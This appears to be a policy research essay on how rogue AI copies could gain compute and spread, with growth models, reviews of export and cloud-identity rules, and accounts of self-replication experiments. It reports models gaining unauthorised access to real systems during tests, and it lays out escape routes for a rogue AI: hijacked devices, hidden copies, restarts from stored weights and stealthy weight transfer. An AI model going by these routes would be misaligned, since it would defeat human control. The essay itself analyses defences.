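The ceiling may also rise without new hardware. If better software halves the hardware that each copy needs, the same processors can run twice as many copies. If that happened every 180 days while the threshold also halved, a control that permanently fixed the hardware within a rogue population's reach would fail after only 598 days.

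These figures assume that rogue copies obtain the better software. A population stuck with one set of old weights could still benefit from better tools, but its threshold would probably fall more slowly. Defences might also improve enough to raise the threshold. The 180-day figure is therefore a guess about both the speed of AI progress and the balance between attack and defence.

### Stored copies that start again

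Even when removal is faster than acquisition, the population may not reach zero. If stored copies restart at a rate of s a day, regardless of how many are already running, the equation without a ceiling becomes:

dN/dt = (r − d)N + s

The population stops changing when dN/dt is zero, which happens when N = s/(d − r). Suppose one stored copy restarts every ten days, so s is 0.1, and removal exceeds acquisition by 1% a day, so d − r is 0.01. The population then settles at 10 copies. A population of 1,000 would shrink towards 10, and a population that defenders had completely shut down would grow back towards 10.

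Defenders can halve this remnant by halving the restart rate or by doubling the gap between the removal and acquisition rates, but they cannot eradicate it unless restarts stop entirely. A narrower gap leaves a larger remnant. In the earlier example, with removal at 1.5% and acquisition at 1.16%, the same restart rate would sustain 29 copies.

A few dozen copies may be tolerable for years if the danger threshold is 100,000. But if that threshold halves every 180 days, it falls to 10 after about six and a half years. If removal later lapses and acquisition becomes faster than removal, a single stored copy can also restart the population's growth.

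*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) presents an epidemic model in which a session with an AI agent can go wrong spontaneously as well as after receiving harmful text from another session. Stopping the spread between sessions would therefore not prevent new cases. The model concerns agents' behaviour, not copies of their weights, but its spontaneous cases have the same role as restarts. The Code Red worm is a more literal example of a restart. It was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on July 19, 2001, but servers with inaccurate clocks kept it active until it was due to start again in August.

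### What the equations leave out

The removal rate in these equations is an average, so it can exceed the acquisition rate even while some copies escape removal and keep multiplying. Suppose defenders remove 5% of visible copies a day but can't find hidden ones, and that one of the original 10 copies is hidden. The average removal rate starts at 4.5%, almost double the acquisition rate of 2.31%, and the total population shrinks at first. But if the hidden copy's descendants are hidden too, they double every 30 days and reach 100,000 after 498 days, only about 100 days later than the population would have reached that size with no removal.

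Moore and colleagues found that small gaps could defeat a defence against computer worms. They simulated filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. A worm six times as fast as Code Red could still use the remaining paths to infect 10% of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted. Similarly, an access control that blocks 99% of attempts on average may fail if a rogue AI can find out which seller lets the other 1% through.

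Removal may also be much more abrupt than the steady percentage the equation assumes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* points out that a coordinated shutdown, a hardware shortage or a failure of shared infrastructure could hit every instance in a model family at once. Copies that share a weakness could all disappear in one day, but the equation would spread their removal over months. The more copies that depend on one provider or one stolen password, the more the equation underestimates the defenders' chances.

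Coordination between copies could favour either side. In the basic model, populations of 10 and 10,000 copies grow at the same percentage rate. Crawley and Tanaka add the possibility that copies work together to break into a system, so larger groups succeed more often. This creates a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual copy has become more capable.

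In their example, a group of 16 copies succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs to succeed in 20% to replace its losses. With modest gains from working together, the group breaks even at about 463 copies. A laboratory that had tested only 16 could wrongly conclude that the system was unable to sustain itself. The threshold also helps defenders, because cutting a population from 600 copies to 400 in one operation would put it into decline, whereas in the basic model it would grow back.

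An access control can greatly raise this critical size. If it halves the number of copies each successful attempt adds, the group has to succeed 40% of the time to break even. By Crawley and Tanaka's formula, the critical size then rises from 463 to about 1.7 million.

That result depends heavily on how much copies gain from working together, and there is little evidence about that. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing software exploits. With the largest gain they found, the critical size would be only about 88 copies without the control and about 5,700 with it. They call their work a toy theory and treat the fits only as a consistency check, since three data points can't establish how thousands of agents would behave. They also consider a case in which coordination overhead becomes so large that the population grows only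 while it has between about 760 and 2,610 copies, which would give it a ceiling even with plenty of free compute.

Growth might not be exponential. White and colleagues found that a virus can spread at a roughly constant pace when people share software mainly within small groups, because infected machines soon have few new machines to reach. A rogue population that depended on one human helper to open accounts might grow similarly. The doubling times would then overstate the danger until the population found more helpers.

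A sudden theft of compute would have the opposite effect. Suppose a population of 10 copies takes over a cluster that can run another 10,000. It has skipped ten doublings in a day. At a 30-day doubling time, it needs only 100 more days to reach 100,000 copies, or 199 if a control has halved its acquisition rate. The control therefore delays it by about 100 days, instead of the 399 it would have without the theft. Staniford and colleagues describe how a worm's author could similarly skip the slow early phase by preparing a list of 10,000 to 50,000 promising targets before releasing the worm. But the owner of a stolen cluster could switch it off, so this route is less useful to a population that can't hide the theft or quickly move elsewhere.

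Both rates would also change as AI improves. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud compute, which suggests the acquisition rate through cloud rental was close to zero. That rate may not rise smoothly. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK AI Security Institute's measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although the institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

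A new model could push the acquisition rate past the removal rate very quickly, although test scores don't convert directly into copies per day. In the earlier example, a population with an acquisition rate of 1.16% a day and a removal rate of 1.5% is slowly dying out. If its copies switch to a model that raises acquisition to 2%, the population doubles every 139 days, and the better model probably also lowers the danger threshold.

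## Which routes to compute can access controls close?

A rogue AI could get compute by renting it from a large cloud provider, renting from or breaking into a smaller one, buying processors through a front company, using machines that someone keeps on private premises, or hijacking other people's computers. Access controls work best at the large providers and barely affect hijacked machines. Even where controls could work, the law has gaps. As of December 2026, the US rule that would make cloud providers verify foreign customers still appears to be only a proposal. The main US rule on rented compute since July's break-in concerns companies from China and other embargoed countries, not AI.

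### Large cloud providers

Identity checks and usage monitoring suit this route, and the provider has to do them because nobody else can see the whole account.

An executive order of January 2021 required the US Commerce Department to propose compulsory identity checks as a defence against foreign hackers. Three years later, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, their resellers in the US and abroad would have the same duty, and the rule would cover a rented share of a machine as well as a whole one.

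The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took comments on the rule until April 29, 2024, and Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* counts 522 of them. Commerce has apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn the rule since then. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The draft also drew on a second executive order, from October 2023, which the White House revoked in January 2025.

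Adopting the draft would still leave a large gap, because it covers only foreign customers. A rogue AI that signed up through an American helper or a US-registered company would fall outside the requirement once the provider accepted the customer as American. The check would also not reveal an AI using an honest customer's account.

A provider could be exempt from the draft's identity checks if it ran an approved program to deter abuse of its services. Such a program might work better against a rogue AI than the checks would. If it monitored what accounts do, it could catch an AI working through a genuine customer. Providers that shared their findings could also catch an AI that had split its work among several of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study of how to set up such programs,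 including one that a consortium of providers would share.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. For models above its training threshold, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, as Ansari summarises the duties. These duties fall on the companies that supply the models, so a company doesn't take them on by unknowingly renting processors to a runaway copy.

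### Smaller providers

Neoclouds are younger cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, that specialise in renting out AI processors. In 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, warned that they had limited cybersecurity. He wrote on X that the next time agents successfully go rogue, "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more ...". Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reports that he urged neoclouds to greatly strengthen their security and asked companies with strong cybersecurity models to help.

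If Sutskever is right, customer checks at neoclouds are not enough, because an AI that breaks in never becomes a customer. Stopping it depends on data-center security, which the neocloud itself has to provide. Neoclouds are attractive targets because they have large numbers of the specialised processors that large models need, already connected. Seizing one could give a small population the ten-doubling jump described earlier, which no other route offers.

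There is little evidence that neoclouds are unusually easy to break into. CoreWeave says it builds security into its whole cloud, and Nebius has brought in the large security company CrowdStrike. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists Lightning AI and Fireworks, which both supply computing services for AI, among the companies that suffered breaches in a few weeks of autumn 2026. The Fireworks breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. But a breach that exposes customers' data falls far short of giving an attacker control of the processors, and the same list includes the US Air Force's Cloud One, which is not a neocloud. The neoclouds' rapid growth is perhaps a better reason to worry. Nebius's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 454% higher than a year earlier, and a company growing that fast has many new machines, employees and customers to secure at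 once.

An AI could also rent compute from a small provider. Identity checks would help only if nearly all providers made them, since an AI needs just one that doesn't. The 2024 draft would apply to US companies of any size, but not to a foreign company that buys its own chips and rents them out from abroad.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, helped investigate July's break-in. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that begins with an AI taking over the AI company. That AI could use the company's own processors, so it would not need a neocloud, at least at first.

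### Buying chips through intermediaries

An AI with money could buy processors through a front company and pay people to install them, instead of renting. Export controls are the main legal obstacle. Chip sellers have to apply them, and the government decides who gets a licence. But these controls restrict buyers by country and ownership, so they would block a rogue AI only if its front company was based in a restricted country or had restricted owners.

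The history of export controls shows how buyers respond when one route closes. After the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies from China could no longer buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Data centers were built there to serve these companies, and some chips were probably also smuggled onward.

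The US has since relaxed its limits on some direct sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. The licences come with conditions that resemble a compute access regime. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the buyer must use rigorous customer checks to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, and the application must describe the site's physical security. A buyer that rents out the chips must also keep models trained on them from going to undisclosed users without permission. These conditions therefore require some customer checks in Chinese data centers, but only for chips sold under such licences.

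At the end of May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified how its existing rules apply to purchases through subsidiaries. Under this guidance, sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

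### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting computing power in third countries was still possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is meant to close that route. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies covered by the rule. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

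The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to a single data center or to several that pool their resources. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The bureau is taking comments until January 19 and could still change the details.

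Parts of this rule are close to what a control on rogue AI would need. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that access through an intermediary counts, and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. A supplier also has to ask about its customer's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that if a data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. A front company with unclear ownership might have trouble passing these checks.

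But the rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The bureau did not design it for AI systems that act on their own. A rogue AI has no headquarters, and if it used a front company in Portugal or Uruguay, that company would pass the ownership check.

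The threshold is also high for this purpose. By the earlier memory figures, 750 H100s could hold six copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model, or at least 750 copies of a 30-billion-parameter one. At the assumed rent of $1 an hour each, they would cost about $6.6 million a year. That threshold might be sensible for foreign companies that train large models, but a young rogue population could grow for a long time below it.

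The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. That bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Companies that object to the rule can now argue that the bureau is using a power it asked Congress for and hasn't received. An attempt to extend the rule from foreign companies to rogue AI would face the same problem.

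### Privately housed machines

Many processors belong to companies, universities and individuals who run them on their own premises. Using them doesn't involve a cloud provider, so nobody checks the user's identity, and Ansari notes that providers' billing records don't cover them either. An owner could knowingly let a rogue AI use them, for money or out of sympathy, or could do so without understanding what it was.

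Controls here have to apply to the building or the chip. Governments could register large sites and require their owners to report how many chips they have. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. Electricity meters can help check such reports, and Ansari mentions infrared imaging, which can find undeclared data centers by their heat. These methods suit big installations but would probably miss one large copy running on 125 processors, because it would draw something like 100 kW, as much as plenty of ordinary commercial buildings.

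Controls inside the chip could reach smaller sites. One design that Ansari reviews puts thousands of tiny security blocks on each processor, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation, and the chip stops if nobody renews it. Unlike a cap on training, this allowance would also stop inference, so a chip controlled by a rogue AI would eventually stop working. The chipmaker or a government would have to issue the renewals, which would give it considerable power over every honest owner.

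Chips already sold don't have these blocks, and nobody can add them. But the chips do have counters that record their work, and engineers could adapt those counters to enforce a limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest of the hardware designs but also the weakest against a determined opponent, because the chip's own low-level software can reach the counters. A capable AI that controlled the machine would be such an opponent. So while today's chips remain useful, control over privately owned ones will depend mostly on finding them and on their owners' cooperation.

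### Hijacked machines

Customer checks and export licences don't stop an AI from stealing compute by infecting other people's devices. The available defence is ordinary computer security, which millions of separate owners have to maintain, with help from software makers who fix flaws and internet providers who can disconnect infected devices. Amodei's warning about a persistent botnet concerns this route. Closing the other routes could make this one more important, since an AI that can't buy compute has more reason to steal it.

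### What prevention would require

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer one of the fullest designs for prevention, although they aim to prevent dangerous training runs, not the spread of existing models. They combine controls inside chips, tracking of chips and their users, and laws on export and production. They compare the three to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse without any one of them. Rules must be enforced, and inspectors must check afterwards, or people will evade enforcement in secret. The plan even includes quotas on how many chips manufacturers may make.

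Governments are far from doing this. The US has twice drawn up roughly worldwide controls on chip exports and dropped them both times. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system, but the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. In between, Commerce drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to any country. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew it in March. Even these schemes covered only exports, so a front company buying chips inside the US would not have needed a licence.

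Lax jurisdictions are a serious problem for prevention, but perhaps not a hopeless one. The November rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip supplies. A government that wants data centers has to take that threat seriously as long as the best chips depend on US technology, but it would matter much less to a country that could get good chips from China.

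### What delay would require

Delay requires much less, as the growth model shows. A population's acquisition rate is the sum of what it gains on each route. Suppose copies add 1.5% a day by renting from large providers, 0.5% from smaller ones and 0.31% by all other means. These invented figures add up to the 2.31% used before. Without removal, 10 copies reach the danger threshold of 100,000 in 399 days. Completely closing the route through large providers extends this to 1,137 days, and closing the route through smaller ones as well extends it to 2,971. The population still reaches the threshold in both cases because at least one route remains open.

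Prevention needs less coverage if defenders also remove existing copies. If they shut down 0.5% of copies a day, closing both groups of providers makes the population shrink, even with every other route open. Closing only the large providers leaves it growing by 0.31% a day. Prevention therefore doesn't require closing every route, provided that defenders can also reach hidden copies.

The two aims lead to different demands on each route:

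| Route | To prevent growth | To delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud providers | Identity checks and monitoring on every account, including domestic customers | Checks on new accounts that want many processors |
| Smaller providers | The same checks in every country, and security that no rogue AI can defeat | Strong security and fast shutdown at the companies with the largest clusters |
| Purchase through intermediaries | Tracing of every chip through every resale | Ownership checks on bulk orders |
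| Privately housed machines | A full registry and working controls on chips already sold | Reporting by large sites |
| Hijacked machines | Security on almost every device that can run a model | Better protection for machines with powerful processors |

The calculations above don't account for an AI trying harder at other routes when one is closed, which it probably would. If copies shut out of the large providers recovered half of the lost growth elsewhere, the acquisition rate would fall only to 1.56%, and the population would reach the threshold after 590 days. The control would then delay the threshold by about 190 days instead of 738. Chinese companies moved demand into Malaysia and its neighbours, which suggests that displacement of this size is quite possible. But those companies had money, lawyers and apparent legal protection, which a fugitive AI would find harder to get.

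Displacement can also do some good. An AI pushed off the large clouds may end up on slower, less reliable hardware, or have to spend more time looking for compute. But it might instead end up on machines that nobody monitors, where the removal rate is lower. A control that halves both the acquisition rate and the removal rate also halves the population's growth rate, but leaves its reproduction number unchanged. Defenders would gain time but be no closer to eradicating the AI.

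### Privacy and cost

Honest customers would bear most of the burden of identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, agrees with the aim of the identity-check rule but argues that it would be ineffective, put customers' data at new risk and weaken US cloud companies against foreign competitors. According to some of the comments that Akin describes, well-meaning AI developers might also move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. Each developer who moved would take business out of the monitored part of the market.

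In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen support the identity checks despite their limits, but want the US to hold back the draft's provisions on monitoring AI models until it has persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. This seems sensible, because an identity check inconveniences customers once, when they open an account, whereas monitoring continues for as long as they stay and gives them a stronger reason to leave.

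Providers can monitor customers' compute use without reading their data. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would only add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a set limit. This protects privacy well, but it is a poor way to find a small copy. A model running on one processor uses 8,760 chip-hours a year, which is unremarkable for a business customer. To find such a copy, the provider would have to look at what the processor is doing or whom it is communicating with, which would intrude more on customers' privacy.

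False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers and ten rogue accounts, and its software catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one honest customer in a thousand. If the provider suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off 1,000 honest customers, some of them hospitals or banks, to stop nine rogue accounts. If staff investigated all 1,009 accounts first, the rogue copies would keep running in the meantime.

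Better security at neoclouds avoids most of these objections. It collects no new information about customers and gives them no reason to leave, and the companies already need it to stop human thieves. It costs money, though, and a provider competing on price may spend too little on it, because much of the harm from a seized cluster would fall on other people. A government that wanted to delay a rogue population could reasonably start with this security and with identity checks on large new accounts, including domestic ones. Universal monitoring would be much harder to justify as a way to buy time, especially if it drove honest customers to buy their own machines, since providers could then monitor less of the world's compute.

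## Can AI systems spread on machines they have not rented or bought?

In laboratory experiments published by three groups in 2026, AI agents took control of computers and set up a working language model on them. An AI that could do the same outside a laboratory would not have to pass a customer check. But the researchers had left the computers easy to break into, and they measured how well the agents spread without testing how long copies would last against people hunting for them.

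### From separate skills to a complete copy

In 2025 the evidence covered only parts of the process. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five frontier models on the four tasks of replication described earlier, split into 20 families containing 86 individual tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true of nine families.

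This standard is lenient, since an agent that succeeds in only 7% of attempts meets it. A rogue AI might well get ten attempts at copying a file, but probably not at passing a cloud provider's identity check, because repeated failures there would draw attention.

Black and colleagues found that the models they tested could start machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these weak areas or a person helped them.

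Scores on separate tasks can make an AI look closer to replication than it is. If it has an independent 50% chance of completing each of four steps, it completes all four only 6% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's later scores reached 60% in 2025, but they seem to stop in the third quarter of that year, and the institute doesn't name the models it tested.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI models could carry out the whole process of replication, from breaking into a computer to running a copy of a model on it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them ordinary Linux tools, and pointed them at computers with deliberately planted weaknesses. An agent had to take control of the computer, copy over a model's weights and the software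 around it, start the model, and check that it answered a prompt.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes tests on three kinds of target with different weaknesses. The agents knew which machines to attack but had to find the weaknesses themselves. Within a year, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81%, reached by Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33%. Basckeira (2026), in *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows*, also gives 33% for a Qwen model. That model is open-weight and small enough to run on one A100, an older Nvidia data-center processor.

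The 81% measures how often Claude could hack a poorly secured computer and get some model running on it. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's weights on the target instead of copying themselves. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, and then find targets with enough memory to hold them. Without those weights, a rogue Claude would leave behind copies of Qwen, which is worse than Claude at breaking into the next computer.

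In one run, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful step took about 50 minutes. Palisade thinks such an AI would be very hard to shut down because its copies would be in different legal jurisdictions.

Palisade also built a simulator that chains such copies together, and in it Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. That would be a doubling about every 53 minutes, compared with the 30 days assumed earlier. Palisade calls the result an upper limit. The simulator has an unlimited supply of targets, and Opus could maintain its success rate across generations only if the replicas were also Opus.

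### How easy were the targets?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told the Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism reports that he expects the results to look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He still credits Palisade with what is probably the first demonstration of an AI model exploiting weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server. Palisade accepts much of the criticism and says that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately.

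The worm that Guan and colleagues built, mostly at the University of Toronto, faced a more realistic test. In each of 15 runs, it had seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. It started with no information about the network's layout or each machine's weaknesses. On average, it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines, and copied itself onto 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

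These targets were also easy, because the researchers had given every machine a weakness of a kind common on company networks. The 62% is therefore a share of vulnerable machines. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, the worm would reach about 6% of the network at the same success rate, and perhaps less, because it would have fewer machines to spread from.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the worm detected about 80% of weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself after 88% of the successful exploits. A full attack therefore succeeded about 37% of the time. The worm had seven days to make repeated attempts, which probably explains how it still reached well over half the machines. Clark also notes that it used ready-made tools to copy itself, so people had done some of the hardest work in advance.

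Patching known flaws would not have stopped this worm for long. It read published security advisories and exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training data ended. When the WannaCry worm spread in 2017, a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months, but many owners hadn't installed it. If AI worms can use a new flaw within days of its announcement, even owners who patch every month will be exposed for part of the time.

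Guan and colleagues did not design the worm to hide its activity or keep its network traffic low, because they didn't want to publish a design useful to criminals. Their experiment therefore shows roughly how fast a worm can gain machines, but not how fast it would lose them. Going from one machine to about 20 in a week takes between four and five doublings. A worm that tried to hide might spread more slowly but last longer, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

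Real systems can be vulnerable too. In July 2026, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. These cases are strong evidence that AI agents can break into machines that researchers have not weakened for them. They answer only part of O'Reilly's objection, however, because the models did not replicate after gaining access.

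### Can a model move without anyone noticing?

O'Reilly's other objection is the size of the model file. He compares sending 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked machine to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". One expert quoted by Live Science puts the weight file in Palisade's test at about 119 GB. Sending that file takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second, and more than 13 hours at 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a home.

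Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He worries more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. His view on replication seems right for now about the largest models. Only a company with very poor monitoring would fail to notice terabytes leaving its network and an unknown program taking over racks of its processors.

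The objection is weaker for small models. A model with 9 billion parameters is about 9 GB at one byte per parameter, which is smaller than many video games. If the new machine downloads the weights from a public hub, the hacked machine that found it doesn't have to send them. A company's security team might still question why a language model is on a file server, but few households have anyone who would check.

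An infected machine doesn't need its own copy of the model. The Toronto worm copied its model only to hijacked machines with a suitable processor. Weaker machines ran the agent's software and sent their queries to one that had the model. This avoids most of the large transfers, but it means only some of the 20.4 infected machines held a copy. The weaker machines also depend on a connection that defenders might spot or cut.

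TechRadar reports that Anthropic sees a trade-off between stealth and speed, which favours defenders. A worm that sends its files slowly enough to blend in with ordinary traffic will take longer to double its number of copies. Monitoring could therefore slow its spread even if it catches no copies.

### How small can the model be?

A rogue AI population can use far more of the world's machines if a small model is good enough. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers dismissed small models too quickly. These models lose track of what they have tried, write faulty code, and have less technical knowledge, but they can often choose the next step if the surrounding software supplies the missing facts and records what they have tried. The worm's model ran on a single processor and relied heavily on this support.

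Anthropic's experiments, which Zhou and Freeman published in October 2026, included much cheaper hardware. They found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists Apple computers, a gaming PC and specialised data-center processors among them. But the same model could not spread across a network by itself.

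Zhou and Freeman ran the network test on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, deliberately leaving a way in. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, set up a working model on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but made no good use of that option.

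GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device. None of the models that fitted on the devices could do the job.

| Experiment | Model that did the work | Model left running on the new machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, closed models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% of attempts succeeded |
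| Palisade, open models | Qwen | The same Qwen model | 33% of attempts succeeded |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model on one processor | The same model, on machines able to run it | 20.4 of 33 machines in a week |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | All eight devices in four of five trials |

Small models completed the sequence in the Palisade and Toronto tests but failed in Anthropic's, which may well be because the set-ups differed. Palisade told its agents which machines to attack, and the Toronto researchers wrote elaborate software to guide their worm. Both also gave the model targets with processors that suited it. A model of up to 30 billion parameters can apparently replicate on good hardware when people have prepared a lot for it, but it can't yet do so on poor hardware with little help.

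Engadget reports that in Anthropic's tests, copies of a model could pass notes to their successors, which then got better at setting up the model on new hardware. This bears on the earlier dispute about natural selection, because such notes are the kind of inherited difference that selection needs. But the improvement was in a narrow skill, and Anthropic did not test whether notes could also make copies better at avoiding removal.

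### What two million hijacked devices could run

A population on cheap devices would also be extremely slow. The 15 Android TV boxes mentioned earlier together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour, roughly the length of a two-page memo. Anthropic estimates that at this speed a model in the 25-billion-parameter class would need 71 to 150 hours to work out how to run on a new device, and the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start within seconds on the kind of device it was written for.

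Anthropic compared this with Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined capacity of roughly 40 H100s. Tom's Hardware calls the comparison very messy, and Anthropic notes that a real replicator could use a mix of better hardware. An AI with a cloud account could rent 40 H100s for $960 a day, at the $1 an hour per GPU assumed earlier.

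Total computing speed is therefore a better guide than the number of copies to what a population on hijacked household devices can do. Those 133,000 copies exceed the growth model's danger threshold of 100,000, but together they would write only as much as 520 copies running at 100 tokens a second.

Tom's Hardware also calculates that setting up two million devices would take around 6,300 years of an agent's time, but many agents would work in parallel. If each copy made another every 150 hours, a single copy would become roughly 133,000 in 17 doublings, which would take about 106 days. A real worm would take longer, because this assumes that targets stay easy and no copies are removed. Still, slow set-up alone would not keep the population small.

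### Forecasts for the end of 2026 and after

Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for cheap devices to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and think small replicators may be possible soon after. They based the date on past improvement in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for general ability. A model could raise its score by improving at mathematics or writing without getting much better at the long, error-prone sequence that small models failed to complete in the tests. That sequence was also simplified, with some security steps removed. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to deal with real defences and slow hardware.

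Outside experts seem to disagree with Anthropic more about timing than about where AI is heading. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, though he thinks Anthropic may know more than he does. Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher, also expects self-replicating models to appear, but considers it a completely open question whether they will take the form or have the consequences Anthropic describes. He thinks AI will mostly take over the work people already do to adapt malware to new devices.

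Dario Amodei went much further in September, warning that agents could take over the entire internet. His estimate of 6 to 12 months would put the danger between March and September 2027. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the October post as apparently the first attempt to explain how this might happen.

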